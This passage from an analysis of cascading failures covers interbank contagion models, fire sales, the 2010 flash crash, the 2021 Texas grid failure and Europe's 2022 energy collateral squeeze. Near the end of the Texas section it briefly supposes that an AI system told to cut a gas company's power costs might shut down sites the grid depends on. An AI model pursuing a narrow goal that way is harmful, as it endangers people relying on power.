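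As integration, the share of each organisation that others owned, rose from 10% to 50%, more organisations failed. At much higher levels, the first failure became less likely, because an organisation that depends mostly on other organisations' assets can better survive the loss of its own.

They also found that when organisations concentrated their holdings within their own sector, cascades within particular sectors became more likely, but cascades across the whole economy became less likely. If each organisation had few partners, less separation was enough to prevent economy-wide cascades. This supports Perrow's advice to decouple risky systems, but it also means that each sector has to absorb more of its own losses.

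### How much debts between banks add to losses

To assess how much contagion matters, not just whether it can happen, Glasserman and Young (2015), in *How likely is contagion in financial networks?*, compared the expected losses in a network of banks with the losses if the same banks, with the same outside assets and capital, owed each other nothing. They found an upper limit on the difference that holds however the debts are arranged.

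Let δ be the probability that a bank's outside losses exceed its capital, and let β be the largest share of its debts that any bank owes to other banks. Only losses in excess of capital reach a bank's creditors. For a wide range of probability distributions, the expected excess is at most δ times the bank's expected loss. At most a share β of each unpaid dollar falls on other banks, which can pass on at most a share β of that, and so on. One dollar of excess loss therefore leads to at most

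1 + β + β² + … = 1/(1 − β)

dollars of write-downs, and the network adds at most δ/(1 − β) to expected losses.

Glasserman and Young estimated β at 0.43 from data that European banks supplied for a 2011 stress test. If each bank has at most a 1% chance of failing from its own losses, the debts between banks add no more than 0.01/0.57, or 1.75%. This is a generous measure of contagion because it counts a write-down on a loan between banks as a separate loss.

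They also looked at which banks could bring down which others. A failing bank can't inflict more damage on other banks than it owes them, so it can't bring down a group whose combined capital is larger than that debt. For the 50 largest European banks, the debt averaged 3.2 times the failing bank's own capital. Even where contagion was possible, the other banks were usually more likely to fail through independent losses. Most exceptions involved a very large bank and much smaller ones, such as Deutsche Bank and the two smallest German banks in the data.

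Bankruptcy costs weaken this reassuring result, though less than one might expect. In one of Glasserman and Young's examples, a bank at the center of the network has outside assets of 150 and owes 10 to each of four smaller banks, which have capital of 5 each. Without bankruptcy costs, it has to lose more than 80 to bring down all four. If every dollar it can't pay destroys another 50 cents, a loss of 57 is enough. For the European data, costs on that scale, which Glasserman and Young consider large, raise the limit on what the network adds from 1.75% to 4.2%.

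Glasserman and Young expect falling confidence to matter considerably more. In the basic model, a weakened bank harms its creditors only when it fails. In practice, lenders that value their loans at market prices record a loss as soon as a borrower looks riskier. They cite an estimate by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international body of bank regulators, that such markdowns caused about two thirds of the losses from counterparties' credit problems in the crisis of 2007–2009, while actual defaults caused a third. They show how markdowns can spread through a network without any default but don't calculate a limit for them. AI systems that read the same news might mark down the same bank at the same moment. Researchers have begun to put AI agents into simulated bank runs.

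The 1.75% figure is an average over all possible shocks, so it is compatible with a very rare collapse of the kind that Gai and Kapadia simulated. It also depends on banks being sound to begin with. If a recession raised every bank's chance of failure to 20%, the same formula would allow the network to add as much as 35%. This concern is realistic because some banks had extremely thin capital before the 2008 crisis, as Glasserman and Young point out in *Contagion in Financial Networks*. The proof also excludes distributions in which extreme losses are relatively common. Acemoglu and colleagues add that the model leaves out senior creditors, which in effect limits the size of the shock and so keeps contagion small.

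### Simulations with data on real banks

Central banks and academics have tested the danger of contagion by using records or estimates of actual loans between banks to simulate one bank's failure and count how many others fail as a result. Upper (2011) surveyed this work in *Simulation Methods to Assess the Danger of Contagion in Interbank Markets* and concluded that contagious defaults are unlikely but could destroy a substantial part of a banking system if they did occur. Glasserman and Young draw a similar conclusion from the simulations they cite, which rarely produced contagion through interbank losses alone.

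Such simulations usually begin with the failure of one bank while all the others are healthy, but few crises start that way. Elsinger, Lehar and Summer (2006), in *Risk Assessment for Banking Systems*, instead exposed all Austrian banks to the same economic shocks. They found that common-cause failure, in which banks with similar investments lose money at the same time, was a much greater source of systemic risk than contagion, even in a sector where the links are unusually easy to measure.

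Later work models distress as well as default. In *Solvency distress contagion risk*, a Bank of England working paper, Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson (2021) found that contagion risk first rises and then falls as networks become more connected and more regular. They also found that contagion is a particular risk in networks with few links overall and some banks with many more links than others, which is the typical structure of real interbank networks. In the real network they studied, however, the banks at the centre had more capital relative to their exposures, which reduced the risk. A map of the debts is therefore a poor guide to contagion risk unless it also shows how much each bank can afford to lose.

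### Fire sales

Banks that owe each other nothing can still harm each other if they own the same assets. Suppose Bank D has assets of 100, including 50 in bonds, and debts of 90. It keeps its assets at ten times its capital. When it loses 2 on a loan, its capital falls from 10 to 8 and its assets fall to 98. To restore that ratio, it has to reduce its assets to 80, so it sells bonds worth 18 and repays debt. If every 9 of bonds sold lowers their price by 1%, the price falls by 2%.

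Ten other banks have the same balance sheet and the same target. The lower price costs each of them 1, so each has capital of 9 and must sell 9 of bonds. Together they sell 90, and the price falls by another 10%. Each still has about 40 in bonds, so it loses another 4. Its capital is now 5, half of what it had at the start, and it would have to sell all its remaining bonds to return to its target. Bank D's loss of 2 has cost the other banks 50 in total, not counting the effect of D's own further sales.

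The result depends on how many banks own the bonds and how much they have borrowed. If only one other bank had owned them, each price fall would have been smaller than the last. The example also assumes that no outside investor buys the bonds at the low price. Trading programs can sell faster than such buyers arrive, as in the flash crash of 6 May 2010.

*Vulnerable Banks* (Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar, 2015) developed a model of this kind, in which banks sell assets to return to a target ratio of debt to capital. It applied the model to European banks during the government debt crisis of 2010 and 2011 to estimate how much each bank's sales would harm the others. *Stability analysis of financial contagion due to overlapping portfolios* (Caccioli, Shrestha and colleagues, 2014) found a critical level of borrowing below which a similar network is always stable and above which contagion can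 be rare but catastrophic. It also found that diversification can make the system less stable even if it makes each bank safer, because banks that each own a bit of everything end up owning the same things.

This channel is probably stronger than direct debts. Creditors share a failed bank's shortfall, so each extra creditor reduces the loss to the others, but every owner of an asset bears the full fall in its price, so each extra owner adds to the total loss. Losses from falling prices also begin before any bank has failed and reach banks that have never dealt with the first seller. Glasserman and Young conclude that contagion needs an additional channel of this kind to cause substantial losses.

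The ranking is not settled, though, because the channels can reinforce each other. Caccioli, Farmer and colleagues (2015), in *Overlapping portfolios, contagion, and financial stability*, combined data on loans between Austrian banks with a simplified model of shared holdings. In the settings they studied, neither channel did much damage alone, but bankruptcies became far more common when both operated.

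### From banks to other sectors

Eisenberg and Noe's equations can apply to any firms that owe each other money, not only banks. The firms could include a utility that can't pay its gas supplier, or a manufacturer that defaults on a loan because its supply chain has broken down. The clearing model can therefore directly describe how failures spread between sectors through balance sheets.

Glasserman and Young's limit is much less reassuring in this wider setting. Their β is low because banks owe most of their money to households and ordinary firms, which are outside the network in their model. If the network included those creditors, nearly all of a bank's debts would be inside it. With β at 0.95 and the same 1% chance of failure, the limit on what the network adds would be 20%.

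But banks are unusually fragile. The large European banks in the 2011 data had outside assets worth 25 times their capital on average, so a loss of about 4% on those assets would wipe out a typical bank's capital. Companies that run power stations or lorries generally borrow much less relative to what they own, so a purely financial loss should spread less easily among them.

Physical links also differ from debts because the losses they cause aren't limited to the amount left unpaid. A bank that isn't repaid loses at most the amount of the loan, but a power station without gas loses all its output, which may be worth far more than the gas. Creditors can share a loss, whereas a machine usually needs all of its inputs.

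The finding about small and large shocks may carry over where sectors share spare capacity, because reserves of fuel or transport can absorb a disturbance until they run out. Acemoglu and colleagues warn, however, that the effect of a network depends on how its members interact. If a loss of supplies reduces each customer's output proportionally, a ring is as stable as any other arrangement in which all members have equal weight. Stability then depends on whether a few suppliers serve much more of the economy than the rest do. The result for banks depends on a breaking point, reached when a loss exceeds capital. Physical systems often have breaking points too, but someone has to establish where they are before applying the result.

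Fire sales need a market that all the participants use. Energy has such markets, but there the danger can come from forced buying rather than forced selling. When many utilities have to buy gas on the same day, each purchase raises the price for the others. A central bank can stop a bank run or a fire sale by lending money that it creates, but no institution can create gas in the same way.

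## The flash crash of 6 May 2010: automated trading within one market

A fire sale gets worse when sellers act faster than new buyers can arrive. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, note that no news could explain such a rapid fall and recovery. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC bans stub quotes blamed for flash-crash losses*, the crash briefly erased $862 billion in share value. Computers following fixed rules did much of the trading, so the event shows how automated systems can disrupt one another when people have no time to intervene.

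### From 14:32 to 15:08

The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It relies in part on an early version of *The Flash Crash*, a study by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), so the two are not fully independent.

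At 14:32 New York time, with prices already volatile and buyers scarce, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The press later identified the company as Waddell & Reed. The E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, so selling it protects a fund that owns shares against a fall in the market. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed.

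This rule makes sense if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. If the market trades 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program tries to sell 1,800 in the next. If volume rises to 60,000, it tries to sell 5,400, even if the extra volume comes from traders passing the same contracts back and forth.

The first buyers included high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell rapidly and avoid holding much at any time. Shortly before the low, they sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had bought. They also traded heavily with one another. The regulators' staff found that in the 14 seconds after 14:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

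Meanwhile, other traders spread the fall to the share market. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap futures while selling S&P 500 funds or the shares in the index. By 14:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, the only place where the E-mini trades, stopped trading for five seconds. The safeguard pauses trading when a chain of stop orders would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points. Stop orders turn into sales when the price falls to a set level, so one can trigger the next. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set the price at which trading restarted. The price steadied and soon began to rise.

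Many individual shares kept falling. Lower prices triggered stop orders from small investors, and some of these orders could be filled only at stub quotes. Dealers posted these quotes at absurd prices to meet a duty to quote, and never expected anyone to accept them. Accenture, which traded at $39.98 at 14:46, sold for one cent within about three minutes and was back at $39.51 by 14:50. Apple traded for almost $100,000 a share at one point. By 15:08 most prices were reasonable again. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities that had gone through at prices at least 60% away from their 14:40 levels.

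The New York Stock Exchange had its own safeguard, which it applied to Accenture and Procter & Gamble among others. CME Group, the owner of the futures exchange, reports that orders then went to other trading venues that may have had fewer buyers. Procter & Gamble reached its low about 100 seconds after the futures resumed trading. CME had an interest in showing that its own pause worked better, but its explanation is plausible because a pause in the E-mini stopped everyone from trading it, while a pause at one share exchange sent sellers to others.

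### What the trading records show

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including codes for the accounts on both sides. They searched more than 15,000 accounts for those that bought and sold throughout the day but held little, judging them only by their behaviour before the crash. Of these, they classed the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. The 16 accounted for about 34% of trading on the three earlier days and 29% on 6 May.

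The two groups together held no more than 6,000 contracts on any of the four days. But in the minutes before the low, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought. A group of traders that probably included many arbitrageurs bought most of the difference. They could take more because they were selling shares at the same time.

The high-frequency traders followed much the same pattern during the fall as on the previous days, but the market makers did not, and some of them did not trade at all on 6 May. This is good evidence that the fast traders did not suddenly turn against the market, but they could still do harm by working as intended, as Lichfield's imaginary agents do when they cause a disaster. The fast traders' limit of a few thousand contracts was never tested on an ordinary day, because another buyer soon came along. On 6 May the same limit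 left almost nobody to hold what the fund was selling.

The study also found that the fast traders were very good at buying just before the price rose. They accounted for 34% of all contracts bought from waiting sellers, but 58% of the last 100 before a price rise and only 15% of the first 100 after it. Slower traders who post offers lose money as a result, so they have a reason to post fewer.

### How much the sell order mattered

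The order was only about 1.5% of a normal day's trading in index futures and shares. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) tried to calculate how far such an order should move prices. They argue that an order that is small relative to daily volume can still move the whole market, because one day in a heavily traded market is equivalent to many days in a less traded one. They estimate that selling 5% of a day's volume in index futures is like selling 5% of the daily volume of a less traded share on 225 days in a row.

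| Event | Sales as a share of a normal day's trading | Predicted fall | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced sales by investors who had borrowed, 1929 | 265% | 46% | 25% |
| Portfolio insurance, October 1987 | 67% | 17% | 32% |
| Sales attributed to George Soros, October 1987 | 2.3% | 6.3% | 22% |
| Société Générale's sale of a rogue trader's positions, 2008 | 28% | 11% | 9.4% |
| Flash crash, 2010 | 1.5% | 0.6% | 5.1% |

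The formula predicts only about an eighth of the actual fall in 2010. Kyle and Obizhaeva suspect that the speed of the selling explains much of the gap, both here and in the Soros episode. In 1929 the sales took several weeks, and prices fell less than the formula predicts. The formula is based on about 400,000 orders in individual US shares between 2001 and 2005, so applying it to whole markets in other periods is a bold extrapolation.

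The joint report has more direct evidence on speed. The same fund company had made a similar sale some months earlier, partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account. That time, it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May it sold that many in about 20 minutes.

In 2015 the US authorities accused another seller, the London trader Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing large orders that one intends to cancel. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing the following year, but that doesn't settle what caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues examined E-mini orders by the millisecond and found little or no relation between orders as far from the current price as Sarao's and later price changes. They think the fund's sale and the nervous market were enough to explain the fall, though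 they can't rule out that some program reacted to Sarao's orders.

The data company Nanex argued that the fund's program only posted offers and waited for buyers. But according to Kirilenko and colleagues, a study by Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which sell immediately at the best available price.

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash*, point to a different weakness, the breakdown of arbitrage between markets. Menkveld (2017) explains that arbitrageurs normally connect a large seller to buyers elsewhere by buying in the seller's market and reselling in others. When they stop, the seller can sell only to local buyers. An INSEAD Knowledge article on the research adds that the shares whose prices first diverged between venues were also the first to crash. The study acknowledges that its evidence is only suggestive, but it complicates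 the case against linking markets. Arbitrage carried the fall from futures to shares, and its breakdown may have made the fall deeper. In the simulations of Brummitt and colleagues, links between power grids likewise both spread failures and helped contain them.

### October 1987 and August 2007

Portfolio insurance was a rule for selling shares, or futures on them, as prices fell, to keep a fund's value above a chosen minimum. In a simple version, a fund worth 100 wants to keep at least 80 and holds three times the difference, or 60, in shares. If shares fall by 10%, the fund is worth 94 and should hold only 42 in shares, so it sells 12 of the 54 it has left. The rule can protect one fund, but when many funds follow it, their sales lower the price and lead to more sales. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, reports that funds worth $60–90 billion followed such formulas by October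 1987. On 19 October the market fell by about 20%. Leland and Rubinstein, two academics closely associated with portfolio insurance, objected that its sales that day came to only one share in every 500. Kyle and Obizhaeva answer that such sales can account for about half of the 32% fall in their table, and add that market participants had discussed the danger beforehand.

In August 2007 the trouble came from similar holdings. Quantitative funds use statistical models to buy shares that look cheap relative to others and sell those that look expensive, which should protect them from moves in the market as a whole. In the week of 6 August, several successful quantitative funds lost heavily at the same time. Khandani and Lo simulated a simple version of the strategy and suggested that one large fund or trading desk had sold such a portfolio in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere.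 Its trades would have pushed prices against everyone with similar positions, whose own rules for limiting losses would then have made them sell too. The strategies recovered sharply on 10 August. Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' trades, so the first seller remains a hypothesis. The unwinding took days, which gave people time to discuss it, but each manager who reduced risk still made the others' position worse.

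These episodes show that decision-makers can be too alike in the assets they hold or in the rules they follow for selling them. In Kohli's simulation of AI investment advisers, market-wide selling came mainly from similar automatic rules for cutting risk, and spreading clients across more AI companies made almost no difference.

### Circuit breakers and price limits

The five-second pause became the best argument for circuit breakers, although its role in the recovery is uncertain. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of trades in the main S&P 500 fund reached the market later and later as prices fell. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labelled as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could trust the data again. The researchers call this explanation preliminary and accept that the pause may also have been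 necessary.

US exchanges had introduced market-wide halts after the 1987 crash, but in May 2010 the market didn't fall far enough to trigger them. Within two weeks, the SEC was working with the exchanges on pauses for individual shares. It also banned stub quotes later that year. In 2013, the Limit Up-Limit Down rule replaced the first version of the pauses. It forbids trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes on all exchanges, so sellers can't move to another exchange as they did in 2010. Regulators also tightened the market-wide rule. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 now normally stops trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends the day's trading.

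The record since then is mixed. On 24 August 2015, Limit Up-Limit Down caused 1,278 pauses in 471 securities, many of them funds that hold baskets of shares. Because so many prices were frozen at different moments, arbitrageurs found it hard to tell what a fund was worth, so the pauses may have weakened arbitrage, which normally helps stabilise prices. The market-wide halts worked as designed on four days in March 2020 and gave traders time to think, but prices kept falling over the following days because the pandemic was real news. Sudden price swings have also continued in markets that the share-market rules don't cover. In October 2014, for example, US government bond prices shot up and fell back within minutes.

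If many traders sell fast enough, the pause for individual shares might not stop a crash. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, simulated a market with up to 400 AI agents that sold everything they held after reading a fake headline. With 400 agents the price crashed every time, but the Limit Up-Limit Down pause did not start in any of the 300 runs with a headline. The agents' orders all arrived within one decision cycle. Automatic halts outside the AI model prevented the crash. Real traders, however, would probably not all sell their whole holdings in a single order.

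### Why the damage was small

The fall spread from one financial market to another through prices and automatic responses. No shared supplier failed, and no bank or broker had to default for the selling to continue. The crash was therefore a genuine cascade, but within one sector.

Automation made the flash crash much faster and probably deeper, as the fund's earlier five-hour sale suggests. But a crash like this doesn't require automation. Three days after the 1987 crash, when people still traded S&P 500 futures by shouting in a pit, the futures fell by about a fifth at the opening and recovered within minutes.

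The fall also ended before it could do much damage to balance sheets. Nothing had happened to the companies whose shares were falling, so anyone willing to buy could expect a profit. Kyle and Obizhaeva expect crashes caused by large sales to be short for this reason, unlike banking crises, which can last for years. Even the much larger Société Générale sale in 2008 did not cause the recession that followed, which they attribute to the collapse of a credit boom in property. Cancelling trades also undid some of the worst losses, whereas losses from a blackout cannot be reversed this way.

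The timing also helped contain the crash, which came more than an hour before the market closed. Lenders and funds commonly use closing prices to value what they hold. If prices had still been at their lows at 16:00, lenders might have demanded cash from borrowers overnight, and some borrowers would have had to sell more the next morning. Outside finance, hardly anyone bases decisions on a share price that lasts ten minutes. A power company's or haulier's access to credit depends on its finances over months, so such a brief fall had little chance of spreading from the stock market to the rest of the economy.

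## Texas in February 2021: a failure that passed from gas to electricity to finance

The flash crash ended before lenders or borrowers had to act on the fallen prices, but the winter storm that hit Texas in February 2021 lasted for days. The cold cut the supply of natural gas and stopped many power stations. Power cuts then stopped more gas equipment, and the electricity bills that followed bankrupted several companies.

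The main account is *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas and the South Central* (2021), a joint report by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids. It covers Texas and neighbouring states, where 1,045 generating units broke down, lost output or failed to start. For two days ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, was short of 34,000 megawatts (MW) of generation on average, nearly half its record winter demand. At the worst point it had to cut off 20,000 MW of demand. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, most of them because of the power cuts, from causes such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

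### The loop between gas and electricity

Gas wells in Texas bring up water along with the gas, and the water can freeze and block the pipes. Icy roads also kept crews from reaching the wells to take the water away, and a well shuts down automatically once its water tanks are full. FERC and NERC put Texas gas production on the worst day at 70% below the January average. *The Timeline and Events of the February 2021 Texas Electric Grid Blackouts* (King, Rhodes and colleagues, 2021), a University of Texas study, cites a government estimate that production fell by almost half. Power stations had to compete with freezing households for the remaining gas. Only 29% of the gas-fired units that ran short had firm contracts for both the gas and its transport.

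Gas companies in turn need electricity to run wells, processing plants and compressors. When ERCOT orders cuts, local utilities choose which circuits to disconnect, and they spare sites listed as critical, such as hospitals. Most of the gas facilities that the inquiry surveyed were not listed. King and colleagues found that 67 sites in the power stations' fuel supply chain had joined a scheme that paid them to use less grid power in an emergency.

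This loop was a fairly small part of the disaster. According to FERC and NERC, freezing and bad weather caused 58% of the loss in gas production, and power cuts caused 23.5%. Some of those power cuts were caused by ice on local lines rather than by ERCOT's orders. Gas shortages caused 27% of the failures at generating units, whereas frozen equipment caused 44%. Multiplying 23.5% by 27% suggests that the loop accounts for about 6% of the generating failures. This estimate is rough, since a power station that needs a minimum gas pressure may shut down after a small further loss. But the timing supports it, because 60% of the gas-fired units with fuel problems had them before ERCOT cut off any customers.

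The cold therefore caused most of the failures in both sectors. Gas shortages also disrupted electricity supply on a large scale, but power failures disrupted gas supply much less than they do in the models of interdependent networks.

### The early hours of 15 February

A grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz in the United States, falls when customers draw more power than the power stations produce. Shortly after midnight on 15 February, generating units in Texas were failing faster than ERCOT could compensate. At 1:20 its operators told the local utilities to disconnect 1,000 MW of demand, and at 1:45 another 1,000 MW. A few minutes later the frequency dropped below 59.4 hertz, the level at which protective relays at many power stations start a nine-minute timer. If the timer had run out, the relays would have disconnected about 17,000 MW more generation to protect the stations from damage,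 and the whole grid might have failed. The operators ordered three more cuts, which brought the total to 10,500 MW by 2:00, and the frequency rose back above 59.4 hertz after 4 minutes and 23 seconds. King and colleagues point out that some of the generators ERCOT would have needed to restart the grid after a total blackout were also out of action.

Texas also had relays that disconnect customers automatically, but the first group was set to act at 59.3 hertz, and the lowest frequency recorded that night was 59.304. While the frequency stayed just above 59.3 hertz, the timer that would disconnect power stations was running, but most of the relays that would have relieved them did not act. A few acted slightly early and cut off about 276 MW. Otherwise, the outcome depended on people ordering cuts minute by minute. Faster automatic cuts might not have been better. FERC and NERC warn that a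 sudden automatic cut could have pushed the frequency or voltage too high and disconnected even more generators.

The isolation of the Texas grid made the shortage worse. ERCOT could import at most 1,220 MW from other grids, while the two neighbouring grid operators imported nearly 13,000 MW from areas further east with milder weather. One of them lost 40% of the generating capacity in its southern area, about the same share as ERCOT lost, yet the two together never had to cut off more than 3,418 MW of demand. This supports Brummitt and colleagues' finding that links between grids can absorb a local failure. But FERC and NERC think that if ERCOT had been able to import more, its neighbours would probably have had less power.

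### The price of electricity at its cap

Texas pays most power stations for the electricity they produce and not for standing ready, so it relies on very high prices during shortages to attract supply. A formula raises the wholesale price as reserves fall, up to a cap that was then $9,000 per megawatt-hour (MWh). The price normally averaged a few tens of dollars.

The formula failed when the blackouts began. Customers without power no longer counted as demand, so the shortage appeared to have eased and the price fell to just over $1,200, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *Texas Court of Appeals sets aside power pricing orders during Uri*. On 15 and 16 February the Public Utility Commission of Texas, the state regulator, ordered ERCOT to set the price at the cap. A staff summary on the Texas Supreme Court's *Pub. Util. Comm'n of Tex v. Luminant Energy Co* page attributes the lack of power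 partly to the pricing error. That is hard to accept, because the error arose only after the blackouts had started and a higher price could not have thawed frozen power stations. The commission argued that a high price would keep the working generators in the market and persuade large customers to use less.

The last ordered blackouts ended at 23:55 on 17 February, but ERCOT kept the price at the cap until the morning of 19 February. Potomac Economics, which monitors the market for the state, calculated in its letter *Issues Related to the State of Disaster for the February 2021 Winter* (2021) that this overpriced electricity by $16 billion. Correcting the error would have moved much less money between companies, because many had their own power stations or had fixed their prices in advance. The monitor put the net change in ERCOT's accounts at $5.1 billion, including two related corrections.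 S&P Global reported that the commission declined to reverse the charges.

A second rule, meant to protect customers, could have raised the price further. After a long spell of high prices, it replaced the price cap with a lower one. The lower cap was $2,000 or 50 times the price of gas, whichever was greater, and gas had risen from less than $10 per million British thermal units to more than $400 at some trading points. On 18 February the "lower" cap would have been $15,359. The commission noticed the problem in time and suspended the rule. King and colleagues estimate that this saved $5.2 billion. Their estimate assumes that the price would have stayed at the cap on 18 February, but by the market monitor's reasoning, the price should not have been at the cap that day.

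### Brazos Electric and the unpaid bills

A utility that had to buy 1,000 MW for three days would normally have paid about $2 million, at $30 per MWh. At $9,000 per MWh, the same power cost $648 million. Brazos Electric, a cooperative that supplied power in 68 Texas counties, received a bill of about $2.1 billion. Its credit ratings were A+ and A (Claims Journal, *Texas Power Firm Hit With $2.1 Billion Bill Files for Bankruptcy*, 2021), so lenders had considered it quite safe. It filed for bankruptcy on 1 March.

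*Brazos Electric Power Cooperative, Inc. v. Electric Reliability Council of Texas, Inc* (2022), a letter from ERCOT to the commission, reports that Brazos still owed $1.9 billion after ERCOT had taken about $350 million in collateral, as its rules prescribe. More than $1.1 billion of that debt came from the regulators' orders that raised the price to the cap, so the orders more than doubled what Brazos owed. Brazos accepted that it owed about $762 million.

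ERCOT stands between buyers and sellers, so when buyers don't pay, it has to pay sellers less. By May 2021, unpaid bills had left a shortfall of $2.99 billion. The standing rule divided such losses among everyone in the market according to how much electricity they traded, but it allowed ERCOT to collect only $2.5 million every 30 days. King and colleagues report that full repayment would have taken 96 years at that rate.

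The state found quicker ways to spread the loss. ERCOT first reduced the shortfall that Brazos had caused by using about $600 million from a separate fund of charges for congested power lines. A new law then let it borrow up to $800 million from the state at low interest, and market members repay the loan through charges over 30 years. The Public Utility Commission of Texas said the wholesale market needed this funding to keep working. Brazos agreed to sell its gas-fired power stations and leave the wholesale market. Its creditors could take about 65% of what it owed them, some at once and the rest over 12 years, or wait 30 years for the full amount. Nearly all the money went to creditors who chose the first option. ERCOT announced the third annual instalment in December 2025, almost five years after the storm (ERCOT, 2025).

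The result resembles the complete network in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues. ERCOT sent 755 notices about shares in the $1.29 billion that Brazos owed to market members, and 316 of those shares totalled only $1.2 million. The loss would have ruined a single creditor, but it was spread across many companies in amounts that most could bear. Most of the other bankruptcies that King and colleagues list were of electricity retailers, which the high prices hit directly. No US bank failed in 2021. The losses were also often gains for other companies. The pipeline company Energy Transfer expected to make $2.4 billion from the storm, while Vistra, which owns power stations and sells electricity to households, expected to lose about $2 billion.

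The physical damage was far larger than the unpaid bills. FERC and NERC cite an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas that the outages cost the Texas economy between $80 billion and $130 billion. More than 14 million people had to boil their drinking water, and output of refined fuels and petrochemicals fell by half from January to February. These losses came from shortages of power, gas and water, and would have occurred even if every company had paid its bills.

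### What rules did and what people did

| Step in Texas | What caused it |
|---|---|
| Power stations shut down after false readings from frozen sensors | Automatic protection |
| Gas wells stop producing | Ice, full water tanks, and operators who closed wells to protect them |
| 10,500 MW of demand cut off by 2:00 | Orders from ERCOT's operators; local utilities chose the circuits |
| A further 276 MW cut off | Automatic relays |
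| Price falls to about $1,200 | A formula |
| Price rises to $9,000 and stays there | The commission's orders and ERCOT's decision to extend them |
| ERCOT takes collateral and pays sellers less | Standing market rules |
| State loan and Brazos settlement | Legislators, regulators, creditors and a court |

AI played no known part in the failure. Most of the automation followed fixed rules, and the cold would have stopped wells and power stations with or without it. Software mattered more where a rule applied to a situation its designers had not considered. The price formula treated people in blackouts as if they didn't want electricity, and the cap meant to protect customers was about to rise above the ordinary cap. Gas operators made a similar mistake without any software when they enrolled sites in the emergency scheme for the payment and overlooked how shutting those sites down would affect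 the power supply. An AI system instructed to reduce a gas company's electricity costs might well enrol the same sites.

Human operators stopped the physical cascade by cutting power to customers, and warmer weather then let power stations return to service. The cuts saved the grid but left households in the cold, and they were so large that utilities often couldn't rotate them from one area to another. The financial trouble moved slowly enough for courts and legislators to deal with it over months.

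### Europe in 2022: solvent companies that ran short of cash

Brazos failed because it owed more than it could pay. In the European energy crisis of 2022, companies that were profitable on paper nearly failed because they had to raise large amounts of cash within days. Russia had cut gas deliveries to Europe, and in late August the benchmark gas price rose above €300 per MWh, more than ten times its usual level before 2021. Electricity prices rose too, because gas-fired power stations often set them.

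Power producers commonly sell futures to fix the price of electricity they will generate later. A futures contract gains or loses value every day, and the clearing house, which guarantees payment between the two sides, collects each day's loss in cash. It also requires a deposit, which it raises when prices become more volatile.

Suppose a producer will generate one million MWh next year at a cost of €40 per MWh. It sells futures for the whole amount at €100 per MWh, which secures a profit of €60 million. The clearing house first requires a deposit of 10% of the contracts' value, then raises it to 20% when the price jumps to €400.

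| | Price stays at €100 | Price rises to €400 |
|---|---|---|
| Income from next year's electricity | €100 million | €400 million |
| Result on the futures | €0 | –€300 million |
| Total income after delivery | €100 million | €100 million |
| Cash needed before delivery | €10 million | €380 million |

The profit is the same in both columns, because the electricity gains exactly as much as the futures lose. But the producer has to cover the loss on the futures now and earns the money back only as it delivers the electricity. If it has €150 million in cash and credit, it is €230 million short. It can buy back its futures to avoid further demands, but this forced buying pushes the price up and increases the demands on other producers.

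Some large producers faced this problem. Fortum, a Finnish power company, reported that its collateral had risen by €1 billion in one week, to about €5 billion. On Friday 2 September, Russia's Gazprom announced that the Nord Stream 1 pipeline would stay shut. Over the weekend, before markets reopened, the Swedish and Finnish governments announced a total of about €33 billion in loans and guarantees for power companies. Finland also agreed to lend Fortum up to €2.35 billion. Britain set up a similar scheme of up to £40 billion, and the European Union let energy companies use bank guarantees in place of some of the cash collateral.

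The trouble spread through prices and balance sheets, first from gas to electricity and then to the markets where producers protect themselves against price changes. Formulas largely determined the size of the demands for cash, and the daily deadlines were fixed, but people had decided how many futures to sell and how much cash to keep. AI again played no known part. Public credit stopped the spread because most of these producers would eventually get their money back. Credit alone could not save the German gas importer Uniper, which suffered real losses because it had to replace missing Russian gas at market prices while selling to many customers at older, lower ones. Germany nationalised the company.

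The weekend gave the governments two days to act. They might not have that time if clearing houses demanded cash every hour, or if trading agents bought back futures as soon as credit ran low. Collateral is still useful, because without it a producer's failure would pass directly to the companies that had bought its futures, as Brazos's failure passed to the companies that had sold electricity in Texas.

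### Repairs and later winters

After a winter storm caused blackouts in Texas in 2011, federal investigators recommended that power stations prepare better for the cold, but the advice was voluntary. More than 40% of the generating companies questioned in ERCOT and the area around Louisiana said they had not adopted specific recommendations. In 2021, 81% of the freezing failures happened at temperatures above the minimum the unit's owner had stated.

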